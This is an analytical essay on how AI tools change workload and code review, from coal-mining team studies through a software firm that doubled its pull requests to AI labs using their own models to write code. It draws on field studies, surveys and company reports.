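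Kelly (1979), in *Job redesign*, questioned the explanation. After reviewing published cases and some new ones, Kelly argued that redesigned jobs usually raise performance through pay, control, better methods and staff cuts, and seldom by making work more satisfying. Kelly also argued that redesign has drawbacks for workers, including harder work and lost jobs. The composite face fits part of this account, since its pay system rewarded finishing the cycle and its success made a supervisor redundant. The best evidence against the account is that two adjacent composite teams had the same pay agreement but coped differently with a heavier load. Their output differed by only a few per cent, however, so pay could explain much of the larger gap between the conventional and composite faces.

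Trist blames resistance from above for the limited spread of composite working, though critics could take it as a sign that the method was less useful than the researchers thought. The regional coal board stopped the South Yorkshire research and objected to any mention of the new method in the 1951 paper, because it feared losing control while it was trying to mechanise. Another coalfield began introducing self-managing groups in six pits, but a new chairman ended the research there. Separate pay deals for different kinds of worker then broke up the groups, and the conventional system returned within a year or two. The National Coal Board did not dispute the Durham results, but it was busy closing uneconomic pits and did not want to upset its agreements with the union.

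This reply is convincing about the board's motives, but less so when Trist also suggests unconscious envy of the innovators. Some obstacles also came from workers. In an American mine that tried self-managing groups in the 1970s, productivity and safety improved, but miners outside the trial resented the privileges of those inside it, and the dispute split their union. An arrangement that works well for one team can be hard to extend if it changes everyone else's pay and status.

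Group working in a broader sense lasted longer than Trist's history suggests. Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, found that British miners kept a good deal of control over their work even as pay and machinery changed. They lost it only when the industry introduced full automation, including surveillance systems that let managers monitor the work. So technology affects how much freedom a group has, even if it leaves room for choice.

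The case shows that the technology alone did not determine where the pressure fell. Both teams used the same cutting machines and three-shift cycle, but one passed its problems to the next shift and to its supervisors, while the other dealt with most of them itself. That conclusion would hold even if the figures were very inaccurate.

The miners' solution is harder to apply to a checkpoint. Trist and colleagues limit their general conclusion to work in which team members can do each other's jobs, and the staff who draft contracts cannot do the lawyers' jobs. Reviewers also need some independence from the people whose work they review. If drafters and lawyers shared a bonus for contracts completed, the drafters might take more care, but the lawyers would have a reason to approve doubtful contracts. Something like this happened on the composite faces, where the bonus depended on the volume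 of coal. As the seam got worse and the shifts got shorter, the teams at first extracted as much coal as before, but they sent out more and more stone with it.

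## A technology company where AI widened jobs and raised the pace

Rotation worked on the composite coal faces because the men had qualified in each other's jobs. Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, seems to offer office staff the same flexibility without the training, since someone who never learned to program can now describe a program and get one. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, observed how people at an American technology company used generative AI. Their article *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, published in the *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026, reports their first findings from research that was still in progress.

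### Eight months of fieldwork

The company had about 200 employees, and the fieldwork ran from April to December 2025. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, the researchers spent two days a week on site and interviewed people in engineering, product, design and operations. Ye told Laura Counts of the university's business school about attending meetings, watching how people moved between tasks and tools, and holding more than 40 interviews. Ye asked people to describe their work and the tasks they now attempted but would once have left alone.

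Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports that employees had broad access to AI tools but the company did not require anyone to use them. Ye says the researchers started with no hypothesis about whether AI adds to work or reduces it, and noticed the pattern only as the fieldwork went on.

They found that work intensified in three ways. First, people widened their jobs by taking on tasks that a colleague used to do or that nobody would have attempted before.

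Because AI makes a task easy to start, people also sent prompts over lunch, before meetings or in the evening when an idea came to them. Each prompt takes a moment to write, but someone then has to read the answer. Some employees found their breaks less refreshing.

Third, people kept more tasks going at once. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the article's description of staff who wrote code by hand while AI produced another version, or ran several AI agents in parallel. Because AI could work in the background, some revived jobs they had long put off. As a result, they constantly switched between tasks, frequently checked AI output and had a growing number of unfinished tasks. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found complacency under these same conditions.

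People often enjoyed it. They described momentum and a sense of being able to do more at particular moments of using AI, but looking back over their work as a whole, some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. Rasmussen had expected workers to resist a growing workload by finding easier ways to do the job. Here they used an easier way to take on more, so the resistance that might have limited the workload was weak at first.

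### How a product manager's code becomes an engineer's work

Ranganathan and Ye report that product managers and researchers at this company began to write code with AI, which is normally engineers' work. Engineers then had to review and correct the code and coach the people who had produced it. Scientific American describes engineers helping co-workers whose "vibe coding" (building software by describing it to an AI system) had produced something incomplete.

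Product managers can create work for engineers when they use AI to write code. They used to request a small feature, and the engineers decided whether and when to build it. Now they can bring the engineers a half-working program instead. The engineers have to decide whether to accept it, and turning it down means rejecting something a colleague has already made. The remaining work is also likely to be the hard part, such as handling unusual cases and making the code fit the company's standards. If the product manager can't explain how the code works, the engineers have to talk through each correction as well as leave a comment on it.

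The arrangement still saves engineers time if they would have built the feature anyway and checking the product manager's version is quicker than writing their own. But if nobody would have attempted the feature without AI, all the time engineers spend on it is extra work.

A modest amount of such work could overwhelm the time available for review. Suppose a company of 200 people has 20 engineers, who each set aside five hours a week to review code. Their own team's changes take up 85 of those 100 hours. Then 40 colleagues in other departments each send in one small program a week, and each program takes an engineer 45 minutes to check, correct and explain. That adds 30 hours, so review now needs 115 hours a week when only 100 are set aside. The engineers have to work longer, review less carefully or take time from their own coding. Yet 30 hours is less than 0.4% of the company's 8,000 working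 hours a week, so the increase would almost certainly not show up in a study of average hours.

OpenAI has described the same widening of jobs in other functions, such as a salesperson who explores a customer dataset instead of handing it to an analyst. This saves the analyst work if the salesperson gets it right, but may add work if someone has to find out why the sales team's figures differ from the finance department's.

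The clearest count of work passing to people outside the faster team comes from a late 2024 survey of Danish workers in 11 occupations. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that 4% of workers who had never used an AI chatbot had new work because of one. Among teachers who had never used one, the figure was 10%, and most of their new work was monitoring and responding to students' use of AI. Overall, checking (quality review, ethics and compliance) made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks that workers described.

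Experienced staff may also have less time for reviewing if they use AI to write more code. Scientific American cites a 2025 Harvard Business School working paper which found that open-source developers with AI shifted their time towards writing code and away from tasks such as reviewing other people's contributions. Ranganathan and Ye did not measure whether this happened to the engineers in their study or how long reviews took, though other researchers have measured review times at other software companies.

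### How speed became an expectation

In the interview with Counts, Ye describes a cycle in which people who can do more produce more, others come to expect it, and that expectation pushes them to take on still more. This can happen without a manager announcing a new target. If one product manager shows a working prototype the day after a meeting, a colleague who needs a week starts to look slow, even though a week was normal a few months earlier. Woods described the same stretching, but here the staff did much of it themselves.

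One person can't easily opt out of this. If an employee stops prompting AI during lunch, colleagues can see some lost output but not the benefit, which is a clearer head later in the afternoon. An engineer's help with someone else's code may be just as hard to see, because the finished feature carries the product manager's name. Managers who judge people by visible output would then reward those who create review work more than those who do it.

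The description of AI use as "voluntary" also needs some qualification. Scientific American points out that technology companies have spent years laying people off and asking those who remain to do more. Staff who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may feel they should use every tool available, even if nobody tells them to.

Evidence from other companies fits this account but doesn't establish it. Multitudes, which helps companies track their engineering work, examined more than 500 developers using AI and found that they merged 27.2% more pull requests and saved 19.6% more code outside their usual hours. Its chief executive, Lauren Peate, said interviews suggested that people felt under pressure to get more done, though the data do not prove that AI caused the change. Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, commissioned an October 2026 poll of 1,068 Americans in computer-based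 jobs. In that poll, 46% of AI users said they were expected to handle more after they started using it, according to EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use*. The poll doesn't show whether managers told them to do more or they picked up that impression from colleagues.

### Does AI lengthen the working week?

Economists were studying how technology affects work effort long before chatbots. Francis Green, who investigated why work in Britain had become more intense by the 1990s, argued that some technical change is effort-biased, meaning that it raises the output of people who work hard more than that of people who don't. Employers then have more to gain from getting people to work hard. Technology can also remove the gaps between tasks. For example, call-centre software can send each call to whichever worker is free.

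*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) cites a survey of Danish employees, carried out before generative AI, in which Holm and Lorenz linked AI to a tighter pace and less autonomy when it gave workers directions rather than information. The Berkeley study suggests that the pace can rise even when workers choose for themselves when to use AI.

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives the largest estimate for working hours. It uses the American Time Use Survey, in which each person accounts for one day in 15-minute blocks. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the paper compares the change in hours from 2022 to 2023 across occupations ranked by exposure, meaning how much ChatGPT could help with their tasks. Workers in an occupation three-quarters of the way up the ranking gained 3.75 hours of work a week and lost 3.85 hours of leisure, compared with workers in one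 a quarter of the way up. The average person in the sample worked 35.2 hours a week, so this is an increase of more than 10%.

This difference seems too large for AI use alone to explain. Jiang and colleagues measured whether AI could help with an occupation's tasks, but did not know who used it. If use in 2023 was 30 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupation, each additional user would have had to work 12.5 extra hours a week to produce the difference. AI might also have lengthened the days of people who didn't use it, by raising what employers expected of everyone. But the difference may equally reflect another change in office jobs in 2023, such as staff returning to the office after the pandemic. The researchers adjusted for changes affecting whole industries and states, but this would not remove the effect of a change in office jobs across all of them.

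Their estimates for 2004 to 2023, which cover AI of all kinds, are smaller. The same step up the exposure ranking went with 2.25 more hours of work a week across occupations, and 1.15 more within an occupation over time. They found little relation between exposure and employment, so it is unlikely that people were working longer to cover for colleagues who had lost their jobs. They also found some evidence that surveillance played a role. When jobs moved online in 2020, hours rose more in occupations with greater exposure to AI monitoring.

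The Danish study reaches a different result with better information about who used AI. Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Statistics Denmark, which invited 115,000 people to each of two survey rounds, in 2023 and 2024, and received about 25,000 complete responses each time. Those surveyed included software developers, lawyers, accountants and teachers. The researchers linked the answers to official monthly records of hours and pay up to December 2024, and compared how these changed for chatbot users and non-users after ChatGPT's release. They found no effect on hours or pay, and could rule out an average change of more than 2%. The result held even for daily users.

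One reason is that most people saved little time. In the paper's previous version, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average saving at 3%, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. Of the chatbot users surveyed, 85% said they put saved time into other work tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Ranganathan and Ye saw a similar pattern, although it was much stronger among their subjects.

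### Why the results differ

The Danish records can't contradict the Berkeley study on intensification, because they contain hours and pay but not effort. They may also miss some of the longer days, because a salaried employee who sends prompts in the evening probably adds nothing to the hours an employer reports. A time diary could record that work. The technology also differed, since the Danish survey covered chatbots in 2024, while some people at the company in the Berkeley study ran several agents at once in 2025.

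Averages also combine very different workers. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in summer 2026. More than half of the workers did not use AI regularly, while the 9% who said it saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that in most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers had adopted it. So a company where nearly everyone uses AI could change a great deal while its industry's averages hardly move. This can't be the whole explanation, since daily users in Denmark did not work longer recorded hours either.

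The most serious challenge to the idea that AI widens jobs comes from an experiment by Eleanor Dillon and colleagues, in which randomly chosen workers were offered Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software. *From Exposure to Adoption* reports that people with access spent less time on email but did not change how many tasks they did or which ones. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than interviews at one company, but the experiment tested a narrower change. Humlum and Vestergaard note that workers mainly used Copilot where they didn't need to coordinate with others. Offering individuals an office assistant may change the division of labour very little, even if giving a whole company coding tools changes it a lot.

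Later evidence from 2026 hasn't settled the matter. In October, ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring staff, published *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users*. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026), the analysis covered 9,140 people and measured the span of their working day. A span normally includes the gaps, so one late prompt can add hours to it. People with long days may also be more likely to use AI. In November, by contrast, Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), written for the polling company Gallup, reported that most people who used AI frequently had noticed no change in mental effort, though they spent less time searching and writing.

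These studies make it unlikely that AI has lengthened everyone's week by several hours. It is more plausible that AI has intensified work at particular companies, because the main evidence against that concerns averages, recorded hours or lighter use of AI.

### What one company cannot establish

Ranganathan and Ye had no similar company without AI for comparison, and this 200-person technology firm might have become busier in 2025 for other reasons, such as new customers or unfilled vacancies. The researchers relied on people's memories of work before AI, and an observer in the office two days a week could not see what anyone did at home in the evening. AI is also likely to change work most at companies like this one, where many people write code or work beside those who do. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), which studied more than 20 companies in four other industry groups, describes the effect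 of new technologies on job quality as still largely unclear.

The researchers did not measure errors or the quality of reviews, which is the study's biggest gap on human checkpoints. Ye reasonably warns that constant switching and too little rest can impair judgement and lead to more mistakes, but the study has no count of mistakes to test this. The engineers may have reviewed less carefully, or they may have kept up the quality of their reviews by working later or writing less code of their own.

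Fieldwork can pick up work that never enters a record. An engineer who spends 20 minutes at a colleague's desk explaining why a program fails has done some reviewing, but that work will not appear in payroll data and may not appear in the code history. Surveys catch it only if the people running them ask the right question, as those running the Danish survey did when they asked people who did not use chatbots about new work.

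### Pauses, batches and the engineers' workload

Ranganathan and Ye recommend that companies develop an "AI practice", a set of deliberate habits about when to use AI and when to stop. In the interview with Counts, Ye gives several examples. Before a major decision, a team could pause briefly to hear a counterargument or to say how the choice serves the organisation's goals. Teams could hold non-urgent updates and handle them in batches, so people have uninterrupted time. They could also set aside time to talk to each other, so people don't spend the whole day alone with their tools.

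Batching should help someone who is losing time to interruptions. It does less for an engineer with too much to review, because ten programs that arrive together on Thursday take as much checking as ten spread over the week. Some authors would also wait longer for an answer, because programs that arrive together have to queue. To relieve the engineers, the company would have to limit how many programs people send them, give them more hours for review, or have authors test their code first. A pause before major decisions is more useful for the checkpoint, if the engineer's approval counts as one.

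If only one team adopts these habits and slows down, it will look less productive than the others, so managers would probably have to apply the rules to everyone and stop treating the fastest response as the normal one. A larger redesign of the work may be more effective. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) describes interviews at 58 companies that use its model Claude. People there said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Anthropic sells Claude, but the finding agrees with the coal researchers' principle of designing tools and work organisation together.

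The remedy is a proposal based on the fieldwork, which did not test it. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) examines a related idea, aids that prompt people to think about their own thinking while they work with AI. That research is relevant to the recommended pauses, but much less so to the flow of work between departments. A direct test would introduce the whole set of habits in randomly chosen teams and compare them with the remaining teams over several months. It would need to track the engineers' review hours and the errors they missed as well as how stretched people felt, because a team could feel calmer while its engineers were still approving code they hadn't had time to read.

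## A software company that doubled its output: what happened to code review

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers and told them to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to code. A colleague reviews it and can approve it, ask for corrections or reject it before anyone merges it into the main version.

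*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by Hao He of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues, follows this company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company sells a customer-support platform to businesses and did not limit how much its engineers used AI coding tools. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, with logs of who used AI and when, but took no part in the analysis. The records cover how reviewing changed as the work increased, which Ranganathan and Ye did not measure.

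### How much of the doubling came from AI

In the first four months of 2025, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused all of the increase, because the target put pressure on everyone and other things at the company changed too. Comparing AI users with non-users would not show how much AI contributed, since the early users were already opening far more pull requests than their colleagues before they started using it.

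The researchers instead compared each developer with their own past. Suppose a developer starts using AI in September and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30, while colleagues whose AI use hasn't changed go from 20 to 24. The developer's output has grown 1.5 times and the colleagues' 1.2 times, so the researchers would attribute a 25% rise to AI (1.5 divided by 1.2). Economists call this a difference-in-differences design because it compares two changes over time. This one is "staggered" because developers started using AI at different dates, so the researchers aligned each person's record on their own starting month. Of the 564 developers with enough data, 451 had logged AI use at some point and 113 had none.

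The method assumes that, without AI, the developer's output would have changed in the same way as those colleagues' output. Output was flat in the months before people started using AI, which supports the assumption but can't prove it. Someone might, for example, start using AI and decide to work harder in the same month.

On this basis, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. At the level of use the company had reached by April 2026, output was 1.46 times the old figure. This is lower than the raw doubling because the comparison excludes anything that raised everyone's output in the same month. AI may have caused some of that shared increase, since about a third of the developers counted as non-users had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written.

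The figure could also be too high. Most of the gain comes from the link between output and accumulated use, but productive developers accumulate use faster, so high output may cause some of the high use. Two stricter methods, which compare each new user only with people who had not yet started, estimated average effects of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time, but accept that they are more certain of its direction than its size.

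Developers do not seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. They were active on about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside their usual hours rose from 7% to 11%, much as the Berkeley fieldwork would suggest. The extra days explain at most a fifth of the gain in output.

In a well-known trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer over tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The result cast doubt on whether AI speeds up experienced programmers at all, but it is now out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new recruits took 4% less, though both ranges of uncertainty include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable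 and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because some developers refused to join a study that made them do half their tasks without AI, and 30 to 50% of those who joined held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The original slowdown may also reflect the kind of code involved. At the company that set the doubling target, AI raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022, but by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones.

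The reviewers faced every extra pull request, whether it resulted from AI or from the target.

### Where the extra pull requests went

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, more than the output of each developer, because more people were submitting code. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests for each reviewer. The load on each reviewer grew by more than that because the pull requests were also larger. Each developer's monthly output in lines of code rose about 2.4 times.

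The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, and overtook the share reviewed by a person soon after the June email. These percentages don't show how much the total grew, so the table applies them to 100 pull requests before the increase and the equivalent 310 after it.

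| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| An AI tool reviewed (with or without a person) | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The growth in human review came mainly from approvals with no written record of what the reviewer had checked.

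Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. By then it had used three of the possible responses to an overloaded checkpoint: adding reviewers, reviewing a smaller share of the work, and automating part of the checking.

Review delays initially followed the pattern that queueing arithmetic predicts. The time within which nine out of ten pull requests were finished rose to a peak of about 66 hours during 2025, then fell in early 2026. Careful review was still slower than before output increased, which a manager watching only the overall figure would have missed. For pull requests that received a written human comment, the same measure rose from 63 hours before the increase to a peak of about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure improved because a smaller share of the work went through careful review.

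### What a silent approval means

A silent approval, meaning one without a written comment, may come from someone who barely looked or from a colleague who read every line and found nothing wrong. Half of the company's pull requests received silent approvals before the increase, and about half still did afterwards. Commented reviews became less common, falling from about 44% to 31% of the pull requests that a person reviewed.

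Part of this fall may be harmless, because AI review tools were writing about half of all comments and a reviewer has no reason to point out a missing test that the software has already flagged. But a reviewer who trusted the software and didn't read the code would leave the same record, and Parasuraman and Manzey's work on complacency suggests that busy reviewers are the most likely to do this. Timestamps can't separate the two cases, because they show how long a pull request was open, not how long anyone spent reading it.

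The records also don't prove that overload caused the move to automated review. The AI reviewers overtook the human ones within months of the email, long before output had doubled. A company this keen on AI might have brought them in even without overload. He and colleagues present the review trends as a description of one organisation, with no similar company for comparison. Overload is a better explanation for the slow queue and the later practice of bypassing it.

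### Signs that quality held up

AI-written code took longer to pass review than other code, which suggests that reviewers were not simply waving it through. The researchers compared pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. After the target came in, the AI-written ones took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision. They also received about 9% more human comments and were no less likely to receive a human review.

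The extra 20% is elapsed time, so it includes hours when the pull request was waiting for a reply. Together with the extra comments, it still suggests that reviewers engaged more with AI-written code, and there were no additional rounds of revision to account for the delay. This is consistent with the fall in coverage, because comparing pull requests within the same month shows whether reviewers treated AI-written code differently but can't detect a decline in reviewing that affected all code equally.

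The company also merged a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, 85% compared with 91%. This suggests that reviewers were not approving everything, although authors may have abandoned some of the unmerged work themselves.

The most reassuring evidence is that reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests. A revert undoes a change that has already been merged, usually because it caused trouble. If weaker review had let many more bad changes through, that share should have risen.

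The researchers also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written code soon after merging it. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same collection of code within seven days of an AI-written pull request than within seven days of another one. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, as people who had just used AI were busier in general. After allowing for this, the remaining increase in bug fixes was only 0.3 points, which is easily within chance, and 0.6 points over 14 days, also within chance.

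These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. They are much weaker evidence against slower harm, because both measures depend on someone noticing a problem quickly. A security hole that nobody finds for a year produces no revert, and neither does code that works but is hard to change. The measure of follow-up fixes counts only repairs by the original author. The data also do not include outages or customer complaints.

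Total errors can also rise while the share of pull requests that are reverted stays stable. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4 while pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8, so the rate improved but users still encountered more bad changes. More worryingly, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 2.1 for those that added features. The researchers can't tell whether developers were clearing old defects or repairing new ones, and the difference in growth may partly reflect how AI tools write pull request titles.

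Even if quality did hold up, we can't tell from the study why. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, AI may have written better code than the developers did, or human comments may never have prevented many of the faults that lead to a quick revert. How much human review the company needs depends on which explanation is right. Review also spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues, and a company could lose that without any change in its reverts.

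### Public code on GitHub

Researchers can study code review in open-source projects on GitHub without a company's permission, because the pull requests are public. AI agents now submit many of them. OpenAI's Codex opened more than 400,000 within two months of its release, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026).

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from other AI agents, and only 16% had any human participation. On their own, these figures suggest that people accept most AI-written code without examining it.

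Comparing pull requests within the same projects gives a different result. Where both people and agents had submitted code, a person visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of those by humans, with unreviewed ones included in the totals. Maintainers, the people who look after a project, therefore gave AI-written code about as much visible attention as code written by people. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix an error, compared with fewer than 2% on pull requests by people. A reviewer may give such an instruction after reading the code carefully or instead of doing so. Comment counts used to measure human oversight should therefore list these instructions separately, as Duma and colleagues recommend.

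They also counted every pull request without a comment as unreviewed, because they could not identify silent approvals. By that rule, about six in ten pull requests at the company with the doubling target would have had no human review even before AI use took off. Their 30% is therefore most comparable to the company's share of pull requests with a written comment, which fell from 39% to 21%, rather than the 68% that someone reviewed in any form.

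Other studies of public code disagree. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code, whereas He and colleagues found no difference. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* notes that researchers using largely the same public dataset have reported opposite results on whether AI-written pull requests are bigger, more likely to be accepted or harder to review. The results depend on which agents and projects the researchers include. Public data can show that people still review AI-written code, but they can't yet show whether that review has become better or worse.

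### What happens to experienced developers

An earlier study, *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025), describes a different way of handling the extra work. It covers open-source projects owned by Microsoft, using data from July 2020 to July 2022. GitHub Copilot was released as a preview halfway through this period, when it did little more than suggest code as a programmer typed. It officially supported five programming languages, so the study could compare people working in those languages with people working in others.

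Less active contributors wrote more after Copilot arrived. The most active quarter of contributors reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer changes of their own. Pull requests also needed slightly more rework before merging. The researchers could not see who actually used Copilot, and the tool was primitive by today's standards, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect with current agents. The direction of the effect is still useful evidence, with experienced people giving up some of their own work to check other people's.

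Experienced people at the company with the doubling target did not make that trade. Senior engineers increased their own output by about 42% and the next grade up by 39%, while the typical reviewer wrote no more comments than before. The target may help explain the difference, because it counted merged pull requests and gave engineers no credit for time spent reviewing a colleague's code. The volunteers and staff who maintain an open-source project have no such target, and they have to maintain the code they accept.

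### Survey evidence on failures

DORA, a research group within Google Cloud, found a less reassuring result about quality when it surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. In its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), people who relied more on AI reported that their teams delivered software faster but less stably, meaning that more releases needed an immediate repair or that teams made more unplanned releases after something broke.

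The two findings may both be right, because the company study could not detect this kind of failure. A team can repair a broken release with a new change without reverting the old one. The survey is weaker evidence in other ways. It relies on people's own estimates at a single moment, and teams that were already unstable may have turned to AI. Most respondents (61%) had never let an AI agent work on its own, which had become routine by the time the company study ended. DORA also found that heavier users of AI rated their code quality higher. However, the group had no commercial reason to report the instability, since Google sells AI tools.

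Firms that sell software to developers broadly agree that pressure has moved to review. Plandek, which sells software that measures engineering teams, describes review as an increasingly visible constraint in its *2026 Engineering Productivity Benchmarks*. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports similar complaints from a survey by JetBrains, which sells programming tools. Both companies gain if customers believe they have a bottleneck, so their figures are weak evidence for anything beyond the direction of the change.

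### Planning review capacity

He et al. recommend that companies plan review capacity as deliberately as they plan output. A company would set targets for review coverage and depth alongside its target for merged code, decide in advance which changes can be merged without human review, and track the code that people no longer read.

For example, if each of a team's ten engineers opens 21 pull requests a month and a proper review takes half an hour, the team needs 105 hours of reviewing a month. It sets aside 120. If AI then raises the number to 44 pull requests each, the same standard of review would take 220 hours. If nobody decides how to handle the shortfall, the reviewers will have an average of about 16 minutes for each pull request and will divide the time as best they can.

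With a plan, the team could spend 110 of its 120 hours on full reviews of the 220 riskiest changes, such as those that touch payments or customer data. Software would approve the other 220, and an engineer would spend the remaining ten hours rereading 20 of those, chosen at random. If three of the 20 contained an error that a person would have stopped, the team could expect around 33 such errors a month and would know that it was letting the software approve too much. Because 20 is a small sample, the team would need several months to detect a modest error rate.

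The team would still be reading half of its code instead of all of it. Planning doesn't add reviewing time, but it makes someone decide in advance which code to leave unread, rather than skipping whatever reviewers don't get to. It also shows managers how much more time full human review would take, in this case another 100 hours a month. They might decide to provide those hours, or to slow down.

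Some organisations have worked harder to catch errors after merging. Spotify more than doubled its monthly merged changes with AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), and responded by changing its testing, its monitoring of running software and its capacity to undo a bad release. In the queue model, this reduces the harm from an escaped error, so fewer changes are worth a person's time. It works for mistakes that somebody notices and can reverse, such as a broken playlist, but not for a leak of customer data.

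Many open-source projects now allow AI assistance only if contributors disclose it and a person takes responsibility for the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that such policies are associated with more disclosure and longer exchanges during review. Longer exchanges may mean better checking, but they also take more of the maintainers' time.

He et al. did not test their recommendation, and a review target could fail in the same way as an output target. Reviewers can meet a coverage goal by approving changes without comment, or a comment goal by leaving unnecessary remarks. The number of errors found by rereading a random sample of approved changes is harder to fake, provided that someone other than the original approver rereads them.

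## AI developers: human review of AI-written code

Anthropic and OpenAI now use their own models to write much of the code for building their next ones. Some of this code trains new models, some tests whether they are safe to release, and some monitors AI agents for dangerous behaviour. If a reviewer misses an error, it can end up in a model that millions of people use, or in a test that then fails to detect faults in other models.

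Such errors are hard to undo. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that a flaw may be undetectable once it reaches a trained model, and that removing it means retraining the model. Developers also use new models internally before releasing them, so rules that apply only at public release come too late. This case may have the highest stakes because a mistake that reviewers miss can pass from one generation of AI systems to the next.

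### What the companies report

In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic also reported that human code review had become a bottleneck, which it gave as an example of Amdahl's law.

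Anthropic has responded partly by automating code review. A tool built on Claude now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge.

In September Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which grades work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development, up from less than 1% in February, but none of the work was fully autonomous. "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues observe that a person can do all of that without understanding the code.

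OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same month, reports similar figures. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Until June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. A growing number of researchers were running four or more agents at once. Agents still needed help with long tasks. Someone had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

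A follow-up published in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), showed agents needing less help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs, which is a form of checking, but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users, which is one of the harder kinds of code to write.

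### Counts, ratings and opinions

Anthropic's line counts are measurements taken from its merge records, but they measure the quantity of code rather than its value. The company says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that the increase still implies that researchers are more than twice as productive, if the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones. Some colleagues at METR disagree. For reviewers, the raw count matters more than the productivity gain, because a long-winded line takes as long to read as a useful one.

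The 26% figure comes from ratings by AI. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July records, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude then investigated how staff had done each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. OpenAI's September success rates also came from an AI classifier. The ratings may well be accurate, but both companies used AI to judge how far they could rely on it, and outside readers have no human ratings of the same tasks to compare them with.

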